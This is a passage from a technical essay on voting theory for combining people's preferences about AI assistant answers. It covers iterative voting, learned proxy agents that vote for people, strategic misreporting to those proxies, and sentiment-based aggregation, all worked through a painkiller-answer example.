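Real preferences left even less room for improvement. Grandi and colleagues drew profiles of 500 voters and five options from real Netflix ratings and skating data. Voters revised their ballots in only about 5 to 10 profiles per 10,000, so revision could change Condorcet efficiency by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. In some of the other profiles, the winner under honest ballots may still have differed from the Condorcet winner, but no voter could change the result.

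### What happens with thousands of annotators

A larger version of the painkiller vote shows why revision has so little effect in big groups. Suppose 2,500 people have the same preferences as the original voters, in the same proportions. B gets 900 votes, and A and C get 800 each. B is still the Condorcet loser, but no single person can overcome a lead of 100 votes, so M2 allows no moves and B wins.

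Such leads are normal in large groups. Even under impartial culture, which makes close results unusually common, the chance that one vote could change a plurality winner is roughly proportional to 1/√n for n voters. If one option has more expected first places than the others, a lemma in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* implies that this chance falls exponentially with n. A developer who invited thousands of annotators to make best responses or M2 moves would therefore nearly always get the same winner as from their honest votes.

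The 2-pragmatist move does not have this problem, because people make it whether or not their vote changes the result. With 2,500 people, it lets A win by 1,300 to 1,200. Grandi and colleagues found that it worked quite well with plurality in both of their situations. But a developer who already has everyone's full ranking can calculate a runoff or Copeland's winner without asking anyone to revise their vote.

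Revision is more useful when full rankings are hard to collect. Someone choosing among 25 long answers may be able to name a favourite but not rank them all. With ten voters and 25 options, revisions under plurality took three moves on average and never more than nine. A panel of ten could do this in a few minutes, though its Condorcet winner may not be the option a majority of users would prefer.

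### Does revision make people better off?

A rule could elect the Condorcet winner more often and still leave people less satisfied, so researchers have also measured how revision affects welfare. In *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?*, Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013) studied how much worse the result can get when iterative voting starts from honest ballots. They used those ballots to score each option under the rule in use, for example by counting its first places under plurality, and compared the honest winner's score with the final winner's in the worst possible profile.

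- Under plurality, the loss is at most one first place.
- Under veto, the loss is also at most one point with three options. With four or more, the ratio between the two scores can grow at least in proportion to the number of options.
- Under the Borda count with four or more options, the ratio can grow at least in proportion to the number of voters, which is usually far larger.

The veto result comes from an elaborate sequence of moves. With ten options, it involves 377 voters, of whom only two rank the honest winner last and 337 rank the final winner last. The worst cases for veto and Borda also allow any best response, including ones that push the current winner down the ballot. M2 forbids such moves, so its worst cases may be milder.

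Plurality's good result depends heavily on the measure of quality, because counting first places ignores the rest of the ballot. Brânzei and colleagues acknowledge that using a rule's own score to measure quality is debatable. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* instead gives each voter a fixed value for her first choice, second choice and so on, and adds up these values. By this measure, plurality's worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of voters.

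Its proof includes a recipe for bad profiles, which gives the following one for 98 people and three options.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | A | C | B |
| 33 | B | A | C |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 17 | C | B | A |

A and B have 33 first places each, and A wins the tie. C's supporters then switch to whichever of A and B they prefer, and B wins by 49 votes to 48. If first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the winner's total value falls from 57 to 41.5, because A was the second choice of nearly half the group, while 48 people rank B last. In larger versions of this profile, the loss grows by about one point for every six people added.

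Average welfare, by contrast, rises under plurality. The proof assumes impartial culture and holds whatever order people move in. If exactly two options are close enough to win, revision elects the one a majority prefers, because supporters of the other options gradually divide between the two. Revision therefore corrects the result when the honest winner is the less popular of the two. This also helps explain why plurality's Condorcet efficiency rises, since the Condorcet winner always wins if it is one of the two.

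The average gain in total welfare stays roughly constant as the group grows. In a group of n people, two options nearly tie with a probability of about 1/√n, but when they do, the difference in welfare between them is about √n, because the other options' supporters typically favour one of the two by about that many people. The two effects cancel out. Because the total gain is constant, the gain per person shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and each of a million annotators would gain hardly anything.

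The result also depends on impartial culture, which few researchers consider realistic. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* studies groups in which most people rank three options either A, B, C or B, C, A, with equal probability. The rest rank C first and are equally likely to prefer A or B. If each of the two main rankings has a probability of 35 percent, revision raises average welfare in large groups. At 45 percent, it lowers average welfare when the number of voters is even but raises it when the number is odd. A developer could not rely on this benefit, because adding one annotator can turn it into a loss.

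Later work has relaxed the assumption that people know exactly how everyone else is voting. In several models, a voter changes her ballot only if the change might help and cannot hurt, given what she knows. Kavner and colleagues extended this approach in 2023 to votes on several issues at once, which would suit decisions about the length, tone and warnings of an AI assistant's responses. According to *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, simulations and experiments with human subjects have not shown clearly whether revising ballots raises or lowers welfare.

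*How Bad is Selfish Doodle Voting?* (Anthony and Chung, 2018) studies equilibria of Doodle polls in which people approve time slots sincerely. It shows that even the best such equilibrium can be worse than the best slot by an arbitrarily large factor, but it also gives conditions under which the results are good.

### Is the Condorcet winner the right target?

These measures can give different results for the same vote. In the original painkiller profile, B wins under honest plurality voting, but either A or C wins after voters revise their ballots.

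| Winner | First places | Total value | Condorcet winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 | 10.5 | No |
| A | 8 | 13 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 14 | No |

Brânzei and colleagues' measure counts either change as a loss of one point. Condorcet efficiency rises only if A wins, whereas total value rises most if C wins. The measures differ even more on the 98-person profile. Its total value falls by more than a quarter, but Brânzei and colleagues' measure shows no loss because A and B have the same number of first places. The profile doesn't affect Condorcet efficiency because its majorities form a cycle.

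A rise in Condorcet efficiency counts as an improvement only for those who accept Condorcet's standard. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker present the Condorcet standard as one of numerous criteria in the literature, one that "many feel" a reasonable voting system should meet. Anyone who accepts Saari's cancellation argument, or thinks that strong preferences should count for more than weak ones, can reject it.

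In the simulations that Accurate Democracy collects, the option with the highest total utility was the Condorcet winner in 78 percent of cases under impartial culture and in 80 to 90 percent in the spatial models. A rule with perfect Condorcet efficiency would thus have missed that option in at least one case in ten. The simulations also put everyone's utilities on a common scale, which raises the same difficulty as Harsanyi's weighted sum.

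Researchers have used different standards to compare voting rules from the start. Gehrlein (1981), in *Borda Efficiency of Constant Scoring Rules with Large Electorates*, measured how often other rules elect the Borda winner. The Borda count is perfect by definition on this measure, as Copeland's rule is on Condorcet efficiency, so the choice of measure largely determines which rule is chosen.

A weaker standard is never to elect a Condorcet loser. This should appeal to supporters of both Borda and Condorcet, because neither the Borda count nor Copeland's rule ever does. Every scoring rule except Borda elects one in some profile. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) proves that Borda is also the only scoring rule that does at least as well on this test as a different scoring rule in every profile. With a large electorate under impartial anonymous culture, plurality elects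 a Condorcet loser in 1 in 36 profiles with three options and about 1.8 percent of profiles with five.

Letting voters revise their votes under plurality prevents the Condorcet loser from winning whenever exactly two options are close enough to win, because the final winner then at least ties the other in a majority vote between them. Revision has no effect when the Condorcet loser has a large lead, as B does among 2,500 people.

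## Learned proxy agents that vote for people

Iterative voting requires people to vote several times on a single decision, but an AI assistant makes more decisions in a day than anyone could vote on even once. Turnout can be low even for a single vote. Grandi (2018) reports in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* that only 8 percent of eligible voters took part when Madrid held an electronic vote on plans to renovate a major square. He proposes giving every citizen a proxy agent called a "voting avatar", a program that learns her views and votes for her.

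Grandi imagines a citizen, Sylvia, whose avatar has trained for years on her emails, her social media conversations and the few votes she still casts herself. It suggests voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars because she had read some dubious sources out of curiosity. She notices the mistake and spends five minutes explaining what she thinks. On most days, though, she ignores the political agenda, so a mistake could go through unnoticed.

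### Predicting everyone's ballot

The simplest use of proxies, called virtual democracy, needs only one round of voting. A developer asks each person to compare some pairs of options, fits a model of her preferences, and uses it to predict how she would rank the options in a new case. The developer then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an early example using about 1.3 million people's answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They modeled each person's preferences, then averaged the models' parameters into a single model because a car could not run them all just before a crash. They proved that this averaging settles the disagreement before any vote, since a wide class of voting rules, including Borda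 and Copeland's rule, then picks the same winner, the option with the highest average score.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept each person's model separate. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to other organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff trained models of how they would choose which organisation receives a donation. For each donation, the Borda count combined the models' rankings. Participants who distrusted their learned model could use rules they had written themselves.

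In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng and colleagues (2019) gave a reason for choosing the Borda count. They proved that it is likely to give the same result on predicted ballots as on people's true ones when the Borda scores are far enough apart. Rules such as Copeland's, which follow the majority preferences whenever those form a consistent ranking, have no such guarantee.

The painkiller profile shows why. Suppose each proxy predicts its person's ranking correctly 60 percent of the time, swaps her first two options 20 percent of the time, and swaps her last two the other 20 percent. On average, a first choice earns 1.8 Borda points instead of 2, a last choice earns 0.2 instead of 0, and a second choice still earns 1.

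| | True ballots | Predicted ballots, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Borda points for A | 26 | 25.8 |
| Borda points for B | 21 | 21.8 |
| Borda points for C | 28 | 27.4 |
| People who prefer A to C | 13 | 12.2 |
| People who prefer C to A | 12 | 12.8 |

The errors move all the Borda totals towards 25 by the same proportion, so C (asking who will take the drug) still has the highest total. But they reverse the majority between C and A (the full answer with warnings). All 13 people who prefer A to C rank the two next to each other, so one swap can reverse any of those preferences. Three of the 12 who prefer C rank B between C and A, so no single swap can reverse their preference.

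Consulting more people makes this worse. With 2,500 people in the same proportions, Copeland's rule would wrongly pick C about 95 percent of the time, while Borda would almost always give the same result as it would with the true ballots. With only 25 people, neither rule is reliable because random errors can easily outweigh such small leads.

Borda's advantage depends on the proxies' errors being unbiased. If the proxies consistently underrate how much people care about warnings, their ballots will all be wrong in the same way and Borda can fail too. This is a realistic worry because Ghafouri and colleagues found systematic inconsistencies in human feedback.

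### How a minority fares

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) summarises an objection to averaging that Michael Feffer developed with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton. They consider a majority and a minority, each with its own feature weights that all its members share. Each group's weights form a vector of length 1, so nobody gains influence by reporting larger numbers.

One might expect a minority of 30 percent to get its way in 30 percent of the decisions on which the groups disagree. Feffer and his co-authors found that it gets less, and that its share shrinks as the groups' preferences move further apart. To see how much less, let α be the minority's share of the population and θ the angle between the two vectors. The average then lies at an angle φ from the majority's vector, where

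tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

If comparisons point equally often in every direction, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputed comparisons. For a minority of 30 percent, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups' weights | Disputed decisions the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 170° | 4% |

The majority can take even this share by misreporting. Suppose it cares only about detail and the minority cares only about warnings, so the angle is 90°. If the majority reports a weight of about 0.90 on detail and −0.43 on warnings, its reported dislike of warnings exactly cancels the minority's liking for them. The averaged model then ignores warnings, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority cannot counter this because it already reports the largest possible weight on warnings. Feffer says such an equilibrium exists only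 if the majority is sufficiently larger and the two groups' preferences are sufficiently close. Otherwise, the groups may never settle on fixed reports.

This is a serious problem for averaging, but letting the individual models vote on each pair would not solve it, because a united minority of 30 percent would then lose every dispute. Random dictatorship would give that minority a proportional share of the decisions and remove each person's incentive to lie, but Feffer notes that people may not want a stranger to decide for them. He also questions the options, since a real car might be able to brake or warn the pedestrians.

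### Language models as proxies

The early systems learned each person's preferences over a fixed list of features. A language model can instead draw on what a person has written and take part in a discussion for them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to stand in for people when a group seeks consensus. They judge a representative by the outcome, which should be the same as if the person had taken part.

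This standard allows a proxy to word things differently from the person it represents, which seems right if she mainly cares about the decision. But in a large group, the standard is very easy to meet. When 2,500 people vote on the painkiller answers under plurality, B (the short answer without warnings) leads by 100 votes, so a proxy that voted at random would produce the same outcome as the person herself. The standard is informative only if her participation could have changed the result, as in a small group. Otherwise, developers would also need to check the proxy's individual choices.

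### Letting the proxies vote repeatedly

Proxies can also sit through many rounds of voting, which Grandi suggested as a use for his avatars. Around 2020, in a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, Samuel Dylan Martin proposed a full procedure for combining the values that AI systems learn from different people:

1. Learn a reward model for each person from what she does and from what she says she approves of.
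2. Create a proxy agent for each person, with her reward model as its objective.
3. Put the proxies into a repeated election and let them learn how to vote through reinforcement learning.
4. Stop when there is a clear winner.

The first step is meant to separate people's preferences from their biases, which is impossible from behaviour alone. Someone who always picks the short painkiller answer may prefer it, or she may be impatient and regret it later. If she picks the short answer but says the one with warnings is better, a bias has probably affected either her choice or her stated opinion, but the difference does not show which. Martin thinks that what people approve of is usually less biased than what they do, "or at least differently" biased. However, people might approve of warnings because it sounds responsible. He accepts that developers would still have to label some examples of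 bias themselves, which involves value judgments.

Martin proposes the repeated election as an answer to the impossibility theorems. Any rule for a single vote has to give up some desirable property, so he would accept that agents vote strategically and use their strategic voting to reach stable outcomes. He expects the result to depend less on the quirks of one voting rule. He acknowledges that the procedure builds in some value judgments, such as counting everyone's preferences equally. He thinks it would work best at an intermediate scale, such as an AI system that runs a hospital.

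### What learning agents achieve

Martin links to an experiment with simple learning agents as a proof of concept. His description matches Liekah's *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, a master's thesis that Grandi supervised in 2019. The thesis builds on *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting* (Airiau, Grandi and Perotto, 2017).

In the earlier work, agents with fixed private preferences vote simultaneously in a series of plurality elections and learn only which option won each time. Each agent then receives a reward that depends on the winner and updates its estimate of the reward from voting for the option it chose. This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The agent is like a gambler who faces several slot machines without knowing which pays best, where each machine is an option the agent could vote for.

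A bandit learner has to decide when to repeat what has worked and when to try something else. Airiau and colleagues used an optimistic method, in which an agent usually starts with a high estimate of every option's reward and votes for the option with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than expected, the estimate falls and the agent tries another option.

The main result appears in Grandi (2022), *Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making*. Nine agents chose among seven options in 7,331 profiles, all of which had a Condorcet winner. An urn model with 10 percent correlation generated the profiles. After about 300 rounds, the agents elected the Condorcet winner in roughly 85 percent of cases. They did better than agents that made best responses or k-pragmatist moves, and than many standard voting rules. Airiau and colleagues also report that the decisions remained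 good with more agents or more options.

Learning agents who know only the winner can outperform best-response agents who know all the totals. One likely reason is that best responses stop as soon as nobody can improve the result alone. In one variant of the painkiller vote, for example, B led A by two votes, and two people had to switch together to elect A. Learning agents keep experimenting, so two of them will sometimes switch in the same round by chance, and the reward makes both more likely to do it again.

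The comparison is less favourable to these agents in practice, because each proxy already contains a model of its person's preferences. A developer could use those models to rank all seven options for each of the nine people and then apply Copeland's rule, which would elect the Condorcet winner in every one of the 7,331 profiles without repeated voting. Learning agents would be more useful if people's preferences had to stay private, or if there were too many options to rank.

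Martin argues that simple statistical methods cannot combine preferences over a continuous range of actions. Alamdari and colleagues have since shown how to apply voting rules to a continuous space of policies by measuring volumes. Simple bandit learners are also poorly suited to continuous ranges, because they learn about an option by trying it.

Liekah tested agents on a harder problem, in which they vote on several yes-or-no proposals at once. Suppose three people decide whether the painkiller answer should include a full explanation, warnings and a follow-up question. Each person wants a different two of these, and they all agree that including all three would make the answer far too long. If each votes for the two they want, every proposal passes two to one, and they get the answer they all like least.

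With three proposals, there are eight possible ballots, and with six there are 64. Liekah ran votes with 3 to 15 agents for 2,000 rounds, averaged the results over 500 votes, and measured success by the average Borda score of the winning combination. Some agents used a method called ε-greedy. They cast the ballot with the best average reward so far, but 10 percent of the time they picked a ballot at random. Others used the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which picks the ballot a with the highest value of

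q(a) + √(ln t / N(a)),

where q(a) is the average reward after casting that ballot, t is the number of rounds so far, and N(a) is the number of times the agent has cast it. The second term encourages the agent to try ballots it has rarely used.

The agents often learned to make better collective decisions, even though each pursued only its own reward. With four proposals and three agents, agents that never explored got stuck on a poor result. With 15 agents, learning took longer and sometimes brought little improvement. Liekah compared the agents with each other and with agents that voted at random, but not with a standard voting rule. The thesis supports Martin's claim that such agents can reach sensible results, but it gives no reason to prefer them to a single count.

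### Settings that no voter chose

Liekah also found that the best way to explore depended on how the agents' rewards were calculated. One version used the Borda score of the winning combination, so each step up an agent's ranking added one point. The other halved the reward with each step down the ranking, giving an agent 1/2 if its first choice won, 1/4 if its second choice won, and so on. With three proposals and three agents, UCB learned faster with Borda rewards, while ε-greedy learned faster with the halving rewards.

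The agents' decisions changed even though both schemes express the same rankings, probably because of the size of the second term in the formula. After 1,000 rounds in which an agent has tried eight ballots equally often, this term is about 0.24 for each ballot. That is small compared with a one-point difference in Borda score, but almost as large as the difference between 1/2 and 1/4. The UCB agents therefore spend much longer exploring under the second scheme.

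In Martin's procedure, the rewards would come from learned reward models. Two people with the same ranking could have reward models on different scales, so their proxies might explore at different rates and have different amounts of influence. A developer could put all the reward models on the same scale, but this involves the same ethical choice as adding up utilities.

The developer would also have to decide what counts as a clear winner. If 15 agents each explore 10 percent of the time, at least one picks its ballot at random in 79 percent of rounds, so the votes never fully settle. Reducing exploration over time would help them settle, but a few random votes at the start could then determine the result. In the painkiller vote, for example, the proxies could settle on either A or C, because both can be stable results under plurality.

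Brandl and Brandt's urn process also depends on chance, but they proved that its decisions approximate a maximal lottery, so a developer knows in advance which rule it carries out. The evidence for the learning agents comes from simulations, so before relying on them a developer should at least run the same vote many times with different random numbers and initial estimates. If A won 55 percent of the runs and C won 45 percent, it would be misleading to announce the result of a single run as the people's choice.

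### Lying to one's own proxy

Repeated voting does not avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem either. Let dᵢ be what person i tells her proxy, L the method that learns her preferences from it, and V the whole series of votes among the proxies. The final decision is

f(d₁, …, dₙ) = V(L(d₁), …, L(dₙ)).

f takes people's reports and returns one option, however many rounds V involves. If f is deterministic and meets the theorem's other conditions, someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. The proxies' strategic voting is part of V, so it doesn't remove people's incentive to lie when they train their proxies.

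A person may gain by lying to a proxy that already votes strategically for her, because her proxy's behaviour affects what the other proxies do. In the painkiller vote under plurality, the eight people who rank the options A, C, B and the five who rank them C, A, B all want to stop B, but each group wants the other to switch to its own first choice. Suppose the proxies make best responses, and all eight people in the first group claim to rank B second. Their proxies will then never switch from A to C. The five proxies in the other group can stop B only by switching to A, so A wins.

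The lie helps even if only one of the eight tells it. If a randomly chosen proxy moves first, one lie reduces C's chance of winning from 62 percent to 58 percent, because one fewer proxy is willing to switch to C. But if all 13 people try to make their proxies tougher negotiators by claiming that B is their second choice, none of the proxies will compromise and B wins, even though all 13 people like it least.

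Martin's agents explore at random, so the original theorem does not apply to them directly. But Gibbard's later theorem shows that very few rules that use chance are strategyproof. A process in which 25 proxies influence one another's votes, and any of three options can win, is very unlikely to be equivalent to one of those rules.

The complexity of the process offers some protection against false reports, since few people could predict the result of hundreds of rounds of learning. But people don't need to predict the result to deny their second choice. Anyone with a copy of the program and a rough idea of other people's preferences could also test many false reports and submit the one that worked best.

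Strategic voting by proxy agents would favour people with more information and computing power. Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* warns that strategic voting creates inequality between well-informed voters and others, and that this is more serious with software agents because they can work out complex strategies. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki used deep reinforcement learning to train agents to vote in elections with several winners, and found that agents can learn to manipulate them. A developer could reduce the inequality by giving everyone the same proxy software, but people could still train it on false answers.

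Learning from everyday behaviour would make lying harder. To mislead her avatar, Sylvia would have to spend months writing emails she didn't mean. But the developer would need access to her private messages. Grandi lists data protection and vote buying among the problems that voting avatars would have to overcome.

### Mistakes that further rounds cannot correct

Even if everyone is honest, the proxies may have learned the wrong preferences, and every later round relies on them. In the example where each proxy was right 60 percent of the time, the errors made C the apparent Condorcet winner instead of A. A process that is good at finding the Condorcet winner would then be more likely to choose C. Improving how the agents vote would not help, because the mistake is in the preferences they are trying to satisfy.

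Developers therefore face a trade-off between electing the Condorcet winner and tolerating prediction errors. The repeated vote does best on Condorcet efficiency, but Condorcet winners are sensitive to prediction errors. The Borda count is less affected by random errors and needs only one round, but it often fails to pick the Condorcet winner even when the predictions are perfect.

A developer could find out how much the errors matter by asking a random sample of people to vote on a random sample of decisions, then comparing their votes with their proxies' votes. The developer should compare the winners as well as the individual ballots, because small errors in many ballots can change a close result. When the proxies are nearly evenly split, the developer could ask the people themselves to vote. Sylvia's avatar also depends on her direct input, since she still casts a few votes every month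 and corrects it when it gets one wrong.

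## Aggregating the sentiment of written opinions

People already write about AI assistants in reviews, forum posts and feedback forms. A developer could count these opinions without training a proxy for each person or asking anyone to vote. The usual tool is sentiment analysis, in which a program assigns a polarity (positive, negative or neutral) to each item a text mentions. Some programs count words that are common in texts labelled as positive, while others use a classifier trained on labelled examples.

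For a single item, analysts usually call the collective sentiment positive if positive texts outnumber negative ones. For several items, they usually pick the one with the most positive texts. Andrea Loreggia, in *Iterative Voting, Control and Sentiment Analysis*, points out that this amounts to approval voting, the rule Prasad proposed for AI systems. The usual method counts texts rather than people, so it matches approval voting exactly only if each person writes once about each item.

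### Liking both options

Loreggia's thesis gives an example, from joint work with Umberto Grandi, Francesca Rossi and Vijay Saraswat, in which the count gives a different result from the majority. Thirty-five people write about two candidates, Ann and Bob.

| People | Like | Dislike | Prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ann and Bob | – | Ann |
| 10 | Bob | Ann | Bob |
| 5 | – | Ann and Bob | Ann |

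Bob has 30 positive opinions and Ann has 20, so sentiment analysis picks Bob, but Ann would win a vote 25 to 10. Subtracting negative opinions from positive ones still leaves Bob ahead, 25 to 5.

The 25 people who prefer Ann don't affect the gap between the two totals, because 20 of them praise both candidates and five criticise both. Only the ten people who like one candidate and dislike the other affect it. *From Sentiment Analysis to Preference Aggregation* (Grandi, 2013) gives a more extreme case in which all 100 people like Bob, but 90 of them also like Ann and prefer her to Bob.

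Bob's victory might suit a developer who wanted to offend as few people as possible, because only five people dislike him, while 15 dislike Ann. But it would be false to say that people prefer him.

Grandi also simulated 10,000 profiles with two options under impartial culture. Counting positive opinions and majority voting picked different winners in about 30 percent of them. With two options, the majority's choice is the Condorcet winner, so counting positive opinions has a Condorcet efficiency of about 70 percent. Plurality, Borda, Copeland's rule and STV all score 100 percent in this case, and choosing at random scores 50 percent.

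How often the methods disagree depends on the share p of people who like one option and dislike the other, which averaged a third in the simulation. In a large group, if people who prefer one option are as likely to be in this share as people who prefer the other, the methods disagree in a fraction arccos(√p)/π of profiles.

| Share who like one option and dislike the other | Profiles in which the methods disagree |
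|---|---|
| 10% | 40% |
| 33% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 15% |

The method is therefore least useful for comparing two good answers, because most people will like both.

### A Borda count for sentiment

Some texts also contain comparisons. "Nikon is a good camera" gives only a polarity, but "I prefer Canon to Nikon" shows which of two items the writer would choose. Loreggia and his co-authors use both kinds of information. They sort the items each person mentions into positive, neutral and negative groups, then rank the items within each of the positive and negative groups as far as the person's texts allow. They do not compare the strength of praise between people, because one person's "fine" may mean as much as another's "superb".

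A positive item then receives

α₁ × (positive items ranked below it) + α₂ × (other positive items not ranked against it) + α₃ × (neutral items) + α₄.

A negative item loses points in the same way, except that α₁ multiplies the number of negative items ranked above it. Neutral and unmentioned items get zero. The rule adds everyone's points, and the item with the highest total wins. Loreggia's worked example sets α₁ and α₄ to 2 and the other two weights to 1. With these weights, Ann beats Bob.

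| People | Points each for Ann | Points each for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who like both | 4 | 2 |
| 10 who like only Bob | −2 | 2 |
| 5 who like neither | −2 | −4 |
| Total | 50 | 40 |

The rule does not always follow the majority, even with two options. Someone who likes both candidates or neither gives her favourite a lead of two points, but someone who likes one and dislikes the other gives a lead of four. If 13 people instead of ten liked only Bob, he would win by 46 points to 44, even though a majority of 25 to 13 would still prefer Ann.

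Grandi's 2013 slides set α₄ to 1 instead. If everyone gives a complete opinion and nobody is neutral, the rule is then an ordinary Borda count, which follows the majority when there are two options. With a very large α₄, polarities decide the result and comparisons only break ties. The choice of α₄ therefore determines how much it counts that people find an option acceptable, relative to whether they prefer it to others.

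In the painkiller example, Loreggia's weights select C (asking who will take the drug) whether the 25 people like their top two answers or only their first choice. Counting positive opinions would select B (the short answer without warnings) if they like only their first choice. The new rule depends less on where people draw the line between liking and disliking an answer, but like the Borda count, it fails to elect A (the full answer with warnings), the Condorcet winner.

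Loreggia proves that the rule treats all people alike and all items alike. If two groups have some winning items in common, exactly those items win when the groups are combined, so a computer can sometimes process a large collection of texts in parts. If people's opinions come in exactly opposite pairs, every item ties. If α₁ is at least as large as α₂, an item cannot win when everyone ranks some other item above it.

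He also claims that including another person's opinions never replaces the winner with an item she likes less, whatever the weights. This claim seems to require a limit on α₂. Suppose someone likes four answers, calls one the best and does not compare the other three. Her favourite gets 3α₁ + α₄ points and each of the others gets 2α₂ + α₄. If α₂ is more than one and a half times α₁, her opinions give each of the other three more points than her favourite. The weights in the worked example avoid this problem.

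### Opinions that people leave out

Few writers mention every item. Loreggia reports that the rule performs well when much of the information is missing. *A Borda Count for Collective Sentiment Analysis* (Grandi, 2014) tests the rule by comparing its error with that of a random choice when different amounts of information are missing.

Even if people leave items out at random, comparisons lose more weight than polarities. Suppose each person mentions each candidate with probability q. The points for polarity shrink in proportion to q, but the points for comparisons shrink in proportion to q², because a comparison needs both candidates. As q falls, the rule therefore becomes more like the polarity count it was meant to repair. Ann's average lead over Bob is 50q² − 40q points, so Bob wins on average when q is below 0.8.

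A developer could avoid the gaps by asking for the same information on a ballot. In *Combining the Borda Count with Approval and Disapproval Voting*, García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero (2025) have each voter sort all the options into acceptable, neutral and unacceptable, then rank the options within the acceptable and unacceptable groups. An acceptable option earns one point for each acceptable option ranked below it, half a point for each one tied with it, α points for each neutral option and β points for each unacceptable option. It also earns a fixed bonus. They argue that beating a good option should count for more than beating a bad one, so β < α < 1.

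This means that a voter can make an option lose by raising her opinion of it. Suppose she accepts options 1 and 3 but prefers 1, is neutral about option 2 and rejects option 4. She then decides that option 2 is acceptable too, though not as good as 1 or 3. If α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and the bonus is 0.1, option 2 gains 0.4 points but option 1 gains 0.6, because it now beats one more acceptable option. Option 2 can therefore lose to option 1. García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero observe that this can make strategic voting backfire, but it can also harm an option that someone honestly supports. A larger bonus prevents this particular reversal but gives acceptability more weight.

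### Predicting a group's choice from its discussion

In *Making Group Decisions from Natural Language-Based Preferences*, Mohsin, Luo and colleagues (2021) tried to learn people's preferences from a discussion before applying a voting rule. They collected 53 threads from College Confidential, a forum about university applications. Forty compared two universities and 13 compared three. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which university, if any, each commenter preferred, producing 2,974 labelled comparisons.

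The method has three stages:

1. Tools from Google and IBM score the sentiment of each comment towards each university.
2. A model trained on the labelled comments uses these scores and other features of the text to predict what each person prefers.
3. A voting rule combines the predictions.

For the second stage, they tried ordinary classifiers and a random utility model, which treats how much a person values each option as partly a matter of chance. In the version they tested, the probability that person i ranks option j first is

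exp(β·xᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(β·xᵢₖ),

where xᵢⱼ is the list of features for that person and option, β is a list of learned weights, and the sum runs over all options k. Everyone shares the same weights, so people's predicted preferences differ only because their features do. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β·x as the score.

The voting stage can use these probabilities as fractions of a vote. In one of the paper's examples, a comment calls Harvard much more prestigious than Yale, and the tools give it sentiment scores of +0.7 for Harvard and +0.1 for Yale. If sentiment were the only feature and had a weight of 1, Harvard would get about 0.65 of a vote and Yale 0.35.

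In another example, a parent writes that their daughter chose Harvard over Yale but was happy with both offers. Both universities get a sentiment score of zero, so a model using only sentiment would split the vote equally, even though the daughter chose Harvard. It is also unclear whose vote this should be, since the parent is reporting the daughter's preference.

Mohsin and colleagues trained their models on the two-university threads and tested them on the other 13. Depending on the model and the voting rule, they predicted seven or eight of the 13 group decisions correctly, which they report as 53 to 61 percent. Assuming that people prefer the university with the higher sentiment score predicted six correctly. A method no more accurate than this assumption would get eight or more right about one time in five, so the test does not show that the models helped.

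The main weakness was in predicting preferences from the comments. One classifier got 94 percent of the comparisons right in its training data but only 60 percent in new comments, against 56 percent for sentiment scores alone. Combining the predictions was much less of a problem. In a separate test on preferences learned from the Moral Machine, fractional votes nearly always produced the same winner as drawing a complete ranking for each of 1,000 people from the predicted probabilities.

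### Reading opinions with language models

Those sentiment tools are now old, and a current language model should have no difficulty with the sentence about the daughter. Longer texts can still cause errors. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) has a language model read a student's description of the courses she wants and choose between two sets of courses for her. When asked directly, the model often made mistakes, especially by inventing details when the description was long and named many courses. The paper therefore has the model list the courses in each set, find the matching preferences, and consider which courses go well together or duplicate each other before it chooses.

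Another language model wrote the descriptions for these experiments from preferences the researchers already knew, so the researchers could check the answers. Real students may write less clearly and leave out more.

A model may also supply a preference that the writer never expressed. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to recognise when someone's stated preferences do not determine a choice. It warns that combining such preferences can produce "an artificial consensus". In the painkiller example, someone might write only that she hates answers without warnings. This puts B last but does not show whether she prefers A or C. Because A beats C by one vote, a single invented preference could change the majority's choice.

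As with proxy agents, developers can check the predictions against real votes. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) does this for public consultations in which each person votes on only some of the proposals. It sets aside 15 percent of the recorded votes for testing. The methods it compares include a language model and two text embeddings, one of them trained specifically to represent preferences. That training matters because "always include warnings" and "never include warnings" are about the same subject but express opposite preferences. A good score would still not guarantee accurate predictions for the votes people didn't cast, since they may skip proposals they are torn about.

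### Who gets more influence by writing more

Even if analysts interpreted every text correctly, people would not have equal influence, because some write far more than others and many write nothing. If analysts count texts, one enthusiast can reverse the result between Ann and Bob by posting 11 extra positive comments about Ann. If they count each account once, the enthusiast needs 11 fake accounts to do the same.

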